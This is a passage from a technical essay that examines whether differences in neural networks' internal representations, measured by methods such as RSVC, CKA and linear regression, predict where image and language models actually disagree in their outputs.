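Jiralerspong and Bricken call a direction "exclusive" if it has no linear counterpart in the other model, but they stress that Llama may well have learned what agreement with the party means. Finding these concepts depends partly on chance. The party concept appeared in all five crosscoders they trained for this pair, American exceptionalism in four, and narrower political concepts in only two or three. Most of the concepts labelled exclusive did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, so they recommend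 using the method as a first screening and then testing each concept's effect separately.

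## Do differences in representation predict where two models actually disagree?

Unlike the Gemma experiment, the replacement test that Kondapaneni and colleagues ran on DINO and MAE doesn't compare the altered outputs with the other model's own answers. A large change in DINO's output means that its head uses something the regression couldn't recover from MAE's activations. MAE may still name the right bird, for example because it recognises blue jays by their crests. All four combinations are possible:

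| | MAE agrees with DINO | MAE disagrees with DINO |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement changes DINO's answer | MAE recognises the bird by another cue | MAE lacks the concept and has no substitute |
| Replacement doesn't change DINO's answer | Both models use the same concepts, or the concept doesn't matter | MAE's head weighs shared concepts differently, or MAE relies on a cue that DINO ignores |

If replacement effects predicted disagreement, most images would fall in the top right and bottom left cells. The published results don't show how many do.

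We also can't tell from equal accuracy how often two models disagree. DINO and MAE are both 71.2% accurate on NABirds. They could disagree on anywhere from none of the photographs, if they make the same mistakes, to 57.6%, if they never get the same photograph wrong. Kondapaneni and colleagues report the models' accuracy but not how often their answers differ. ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 must disagree on at least 9.2% of the ImageNet test images, because their accuracies differ by that much.

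### Networks trained on different images

The RSVC paper does contain a partial check, because Kondapaneni and colleagues also compared ResNet-18s that they had trained differently on purpose. The reference network learned all the bird classes of NABirds from scratch and reached 34% accuracy. They compared it with four others. (The backbone is everything before the last layer.)

| Other network | What they trained | Accuracy | Dissimilar concepts |
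|---|---|---|---|
| Different seed | The whole network, on the same birds | Not reported | Few |
| No waterbirds | The backbone without 169 waterbird classes, then a new head on all birds | 25%, against 34% for the reference network | Slightly more |
| Birds and cars | The whole network on birds and cars; the reference network got a new head for both | 37%, against 26% for the reference network | Many more, in both directions |
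| ImageNet first | The whole network on ImageNet, then on birds | Not reported | Most |

Kondapaneni and colleagues conclude that larger changes in training produce more dissimilar concepts. That is reasonable for the order of the rows, but dissimilarity did not follow the accuracy gaps. Leaving out the waterbirds opened a gap of 9 points and adding the cars a gap of 11, so each pair must disagree on roughly that share of its test images or more. One gap came with slightly more dissimilar concepts and the other with many more. (The test images also differ, since only the second comparison includes cars.)

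Part of the explanation may be that RSVC extracts concepts within one class at a time. The concepts for a species of duck describe how pictures of that duck differ from one another. A feature with almost the same strength in all those pictures hardly affects the correlation, even if it distinguishes the duck from a similar species. The network trained without waterbirds may have been missing features of this kind. Or the missing features may lie in the part of the activation that ten concepts leave out. Accuracy and similarity for each class would have helped to test this, because both should be lowest for waterbirds if missing features caused the errors.

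The car experiment gives a more specific idea of where two networks might disagree. The network trained on cars had concepts tied to particular car models, such as one for the Mustang's racing stripe. The reference network had no car concept that combined low similarity with a large effect on the output. Kondapaneni and colleagues therefore looked at the reference network's concepts with the largest KL divergence after replacement, and found one that seemed to respond mainly to orange cars and another that seemed to respond mainly to yellow ones.

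The reference network may classify some cars by their colour, while the other network uses their design. If so, the two networks should disagree on cars whose colour is unusual for that car model. Kondapaneni and colleagues didn't test this, and they call their account of the differences incomplete.

### Similarity scores for whole layers

Scores that compare whole layers instead of single concepts have been tested more systematically. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *ReSi*, tested 24 such scores on networks for images, text and graphs. In two of their six tests, they asked whether networks with less similar activations also behave more differently. For each architecture and dataset, they trained ten networks that differed only in random seed, which gives 45 pairs. They ranked the pairs by how dissimilar their last hidden layers were and by how differently they behaved, then correlated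 the two rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean that the rankings matched exactly.

The first test uses the gap in accuracy, which has the weakness described above, since networks with equal accuracy can still disagree. The second test compares outputs input by input. It counts how often two networks choose different classes, and it also measures the distance between their probabilities p and q by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence:

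JSD(p, q) = ½KL(p‖m) + ½KL(q‖m), where m is the average of p and q

If one network assigns two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and another assigns them 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.063, although both choose the same class.

The table shows results for ResNet-18 on 100 ImageNet classes and for BERT, a language model, on judging whether sentences from film reviews are positive.

| Similarity score | ResNet-18, accuracy | ResNet-18, outputs (JSD) | BERT, accuracy | BERT, outputs (JSD) |
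|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.19 | 0.21 | −0.38 | 0.02 |
| CKA | 0.36 | 0.30 | −0.06 | 0.48 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | −0.11 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.54 |
| Best of all 24 scores | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.56 |

Linear regression is the measure most similar to RSVC's concept similarity. It predicts one network's activations from the other's and scores the fit, but uses neither a penalty nor concepts. For ResNet-18, its correlation with output difference was 0.21, so it accounts for only about 4% of the variation in how the pairs rank. For BERT, it was useless for predicting output differences and misleading about accuracy, because pairs with higher similarity scores tended to have larger accuracy gaps.

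CKA (centred kernel alignment) compares how two networks arrange the same inputs. Let Kᵢⱼ be the similarity of inputs i and j in one network, Lᵢⱼ their similarity in the other, and subtract the averages from both tables. Then

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

with all sums running over pairs of inputs. The nearest-neighbour score finds the ten inputs closest to each input in either network and measures how far the two sets overlap. Klabunde and colleagues recommend this score for vision models if the aim is to track differences in output. But no score did well across all tests and all kinds of data.

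These correlations are also less certain than 45 pairs would suggest, because each network appears in nine pairs and one unusual network can shift the result. Accuracy gaps between such similar networks may also be mostly chance. If two networks are equally good but exactly one of them is right on 15% of 5,000 test images, their measured accuracies will typically differ by about half a percentage point. We wouldn't expect a score based on activations to track such gaps closely.

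The same scores were much better at detecting large differences in training. In three further tests, Klabunde and colleagues trained groups of five networks in different ways and checked whether networks in the same group scored as more similar. The groups differed in how many training labels were random, in how much noise the training images contained, or in how well a coloured dot in each image indicated its class. For ResNet-18, linear regression scored 0.91, 0.94 and 0.99 on these tests, where 1 is perfect and guessing would give about 0.29. For BERT, comparable tests gave only 0.40 to 0.46.

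For ResNet-18, then, a linear regression can show that two networks learned from different cues, but it hardly helps to tell which of two ordinary pairs disagrees more. The pink-square experiment detected a planted difference in cues, so its success is little evidence about pairs such as DINO and MAE, where nobody planted a difference.

Newer scores do somewhat better. In *From Layers to Networks*, Khandaita and Gerken (2026) compare several layers at once. They turn each layer's table of similarities into the probabilities of a random walk between inputs. A step from one input to another is more likely if the layer represents them similarly. Multiplying the probability tables for several layers gives the probabilities of a walk that takes one step in each layer, so two inputs are close only if the layers jointly connect them. They then compare the two networks' combined tables using CKA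 or a related score, distance correlation.

Their best result was for SmolLM2, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, on the same film reviews. The correlation with output differences rose to 0.74, from 0.57 for the best older score. This accounts for about half of the variation in rank, which makes it much the strongest link between activations and disagreement in these tests. But the method was worse than older scores for BERT's outputs (0.40 against 0.56). For image classifiers, Khandaita and Gerken's main comparison covers only accuracy gaps:

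| Network | Best older score | Best new score |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| VGG11 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| VGG19 | 0.11 | 0.19 |

(VGG11 and VGG19 are older convolutional classifiers. For the two ResNets, the best new score used only one layer.)

Layers spread across the whole network best predicted accuracy gaps in the language models, while the deepest layers best predicted output differences. If Khandaita and Gerken chose the layers after seeing these results, the figures probably overstate how well the method would work on a new model. The method also can't combine many layers, because multiplying many such tables together gradually removes all distinctions between inputs.

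They also tried to predict accuracy gaps between versions of BERT that differed in both their pretraining and fine-tuning seeds. They measured accuracy on stress tests, which are unusual sentences designed to expose weaknesses in handling antonyms or numbers. The correlation was 0.41 for antonyms and 0.20 for numbers, compared with 0.23 and 0.12 for ordinary CKA. This is a clear improvement, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained.

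These tests rank pairs of networks by how much they differ overall, so even a correlation of 1 would not show which inputs a given pair disagrees on. RSVC could in principle identify those inputs, since it produces a prediction error for every patch.

### Similar behaviour with different activations

Some of the weak correlations may arise because activations and behaviour can vary independently. Braun and colleagues proved that a network with two linear layers can keep the same outputs while its hidden activations change almost arbitrarily. Conversely, two networks with the same hidden activations can compute different functions if their last layers differ.

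A replacement test would miss that second kind of difference completely. If two classifiers had identical penultimate activations but different heads, the same-model and cross-model regressions would give identical predictions, even though the classifiers might disagree on many images. Klabunde and colleagues mention the same problem with their own tests.

Braun and colleagues also let networks drift at random among weights that solve a task equally well, and then used linear regression to predict one network's hidden activations from another's. The regression fitted slightly better on average when the two networks computed the same function than when they computed different ones, but the type of solution affected the fit more.

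In task-specific solutions, the training data fully determine how similar the network's activations are for any two inputs. In task-agnostic solutions, these similarities depend on an arbitrary choice of weights, and the hidden layer also carries information that the task doesn't need. Predicting a task-agnostic layer from a task-specific one gave the worst fit, even for networks that computed the same function, because the task-specific layer lacked that extra information. Task-agnostic layers predicted other networks' layers well, even when the networks computed different functions.

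For RSVC, this means that a low concept similarity score may only show that the target model encodes information that doesn't affect its output. For example, a target model might contain neurons that respond to images but have zero weight in the head. A concept made up of those neurons could be impossible to predict from the source model, but replacing its coefficients would leave the logits unchanged. The replacement test is most useful here because it can rule out some differences that don't affect behaviour, although it can't show that the remaining ones lead to disagreement.

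The proofs don't extend to large nonlinear models, because nobody has worked out the full set of equivalent solutions for even two-layer ones. Braun and colleagues instead ran experiments on a network that classifies handwritten digits, with 1,024 hidden neurons that use ReLU, a function that sets negative values to zero. They changed the network's hidden activations so that those for 1,024 training images together formed a picture of two elephants, and the network still predicted the same class as before for every training image.

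They also used changes that keep the output exactly the same for every input. For example, one can duplicate a neuron and halve the outgoing weights of both copies, or add a neuron whose outgoing weights are zero. The same changes are possible in much larger networks with ordinary feedforward layers, so their activations can also vary without changing the output.

Braun and colleagues built their extreme examples deliberately, so it is less clear how much of this freedom ordinary training uses. When they trained the digit network from small initial weights, its activations followed the structure of the task. They suggest that common training methods favour such solutions, so large trained models may use little of this freedom.

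Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, studied differences that arise through ordinary training. He trained pairs of small convolutional networks on handwritten digits from identical starting weights. One network learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, and the other learned 5 to 9 first. Both then trained on all ten digits, with the same images in the same order. He scored the remaining difference between the networks as one minus their CKA, averaged over two layers, so 0 would mean that CKA detects no difference.

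In 16 of 20 pairs, both networks reached at least 97% accuracy, and their accuracies differed by no more than 0.2 percentage points. At that point, the difference score averaged 0.139 and the networks gave different answers on 3.06% of images. In five further pairs, the difference persisted after 50,000 training steps on all ten digits. It also appeared when both networks learned all ten digits from the start but saw upright and rotated images in opposite orders.

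Mutlu describes this as similar behaviour with different representations. A disagreement of 3% sounds small, but it is close to the largest possible for networks this accurate. Two networks that make no common mistakes disagree as often as their error rates combined:

| Experiment | Difference score | Largest possible disagreement | Actual disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main, after 10,000 steps | 0.153 | 2.91% | 2.74% |
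| Long, after 50,000 steps | 0.190 | 3.20% | 2.93% |
| Rotated digits, after 10,000 steps | 0.165 | 2.57% | 2.44% |

If Mutlu measured accuracy and disagreement on the same images, the two networks in a pair, though similarly accurate, made almost entirely different mistakes on difficult digits. The study is therefore good evidence that equally accurate networks can have different activations, but weaker evidence that networks with different activations can behave the same.

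One comparison suggests that the difference score and disagreement move together. Mutlu replaced ReLU with LeakyReLU, which keeps 1% of each negative value, and trained both versions for 50,000 steps at the same learning rate. The difference score was 0.155 with ReLU and 0.115 with LeakyReLU, and disagreement fell from 2.56% to 1.44%. With only five pairs, this is weak evidence at most. In the table above, by contrast, the experiment with rotated digits has a higher difference score than the main experiment but less disagreement.

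Mutlu also compared the information in the two kinds of network by freezing them and training new linear classifiers on the activations of the layer before the output. With 500 labelled images per digit, the classifiers' average accuracy differed by 0.09 percentage points between the two training orders. With 50 images per digit, it was 0.58 points higher for networks that had learned the low digits first. So both kinds of network contained nearly the same information about the digits, but it was slightly easier to extract from those that had learned the low digits first. This result also concerns average accuracy, so the new classifiers could still disagree on individual images.

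The study doesn't isolate the effect of training order, because it includes no pairs of networks that learned the digits in the same order but with differently shuffled images. Such pairs might differ just as much, in which case the score would mostly measure ordinary variation between training runs. Mutlu limits his claims to small networks and this one simple dataset. Large models trained on harder tasks can disagree more, as the 57.6% figure for DINO and MAE shows, but the study doesn't show how much of that disagreement would be associated with differences in activations.

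### Changing the image instead of the activation

A more direct way to find out whether two models rely on different features is to edit the image and watch both models' answers. For a photograph x and an edited version x′, let s₁ and s₂ be the two models' probabilities for the correct class. The quantity of interest is

D = [s₁(x′) − s₁(x)] − [s₂(x′) − s₂(x)]

This test would be easy to run on the two networks in the car experiment. Suppose we edit a photograph of a yellow car to make the car red. If the probability for the correct car model falls from 0.8 to 0.3 in the reference network and from 0.8 to 0.7 in the network trained on cars, D is −0.4. The reference network then depends more on the colour, at least in this photograph. Repeating the edit on many photographs would show how often it makes the two networks give different answers.

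This test uses both models' own heads, so it doesn't depend on a regression, a decomposition into concepts or a rebuilt activation. It also detects differences between heads, which a replacement test misses. It can also distinguish models that use different cues but agree on the original images, as the colour and digit models did in the stitching experiments.

The weakness of comparing models by editing a feature is that someone first has to guess which feature to edit. ModelDiff, which Shah, Park and colleagues introduced in 2023, helps with this by comparing how two models use their training data. It builds on earlier work that trained simple linear models to reproduce a network's outputs and gave each training image a score for its contribution. According to Kondapaneni and colleagues, ModelDiff identifies the training images that two models rely on differently when their decisions differ.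 If one model relied much more on training photographs of yellow cars, colour would be an obvious feature to edit.

Kondapaneni and colleagues see an advantage in RSVC's use of the original model's activations, which lets them link a change in representation to a change in output. RSVC does provide this link for the target model. ModelDiff starts from both models' decisions, so it more directly addresses where they disagree, but it doesn't locate the difference inside either network. The two approaches could complement each other, because RSVC's collages also suggest features to edit.

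Klabunde and colleagues used an input test of this kind to check image classifiers trained with coloured dots. After training, they gave the dots random colours and measured accuracy again. Networks that had learned to rely on the dots lost accuracy, while those trained with random colours were not expected to. Two of the five groups of classifiers were not clearly distinct on this test, so they dropped them before comparing any activations. Otherwise, a similarity score could have looked wrong for failing to separate networks that behaved alike.

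Edited images can also mislead. Painting over a blue jay's tail may leave an unnatural patch, and two models may respond differently because of the patch rather than the missing tail. A control edit of the same size elsewhere in the picture would show how much of D comes from the editing. Some concepts are also hard to edit separately. For example, removing the hands from a photograph of someone lifting a barbell leaves the barbell unsupported.

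None of the studies discussed here used replacement effects to predict which new images two models would classify differently. The RSVC test comes close, because it records a class for every patch. But if replacing the tail coefficient changed DINO's prediction for a picture to "magpie", for example, nobody checked whether MAE also predicted "magpie".
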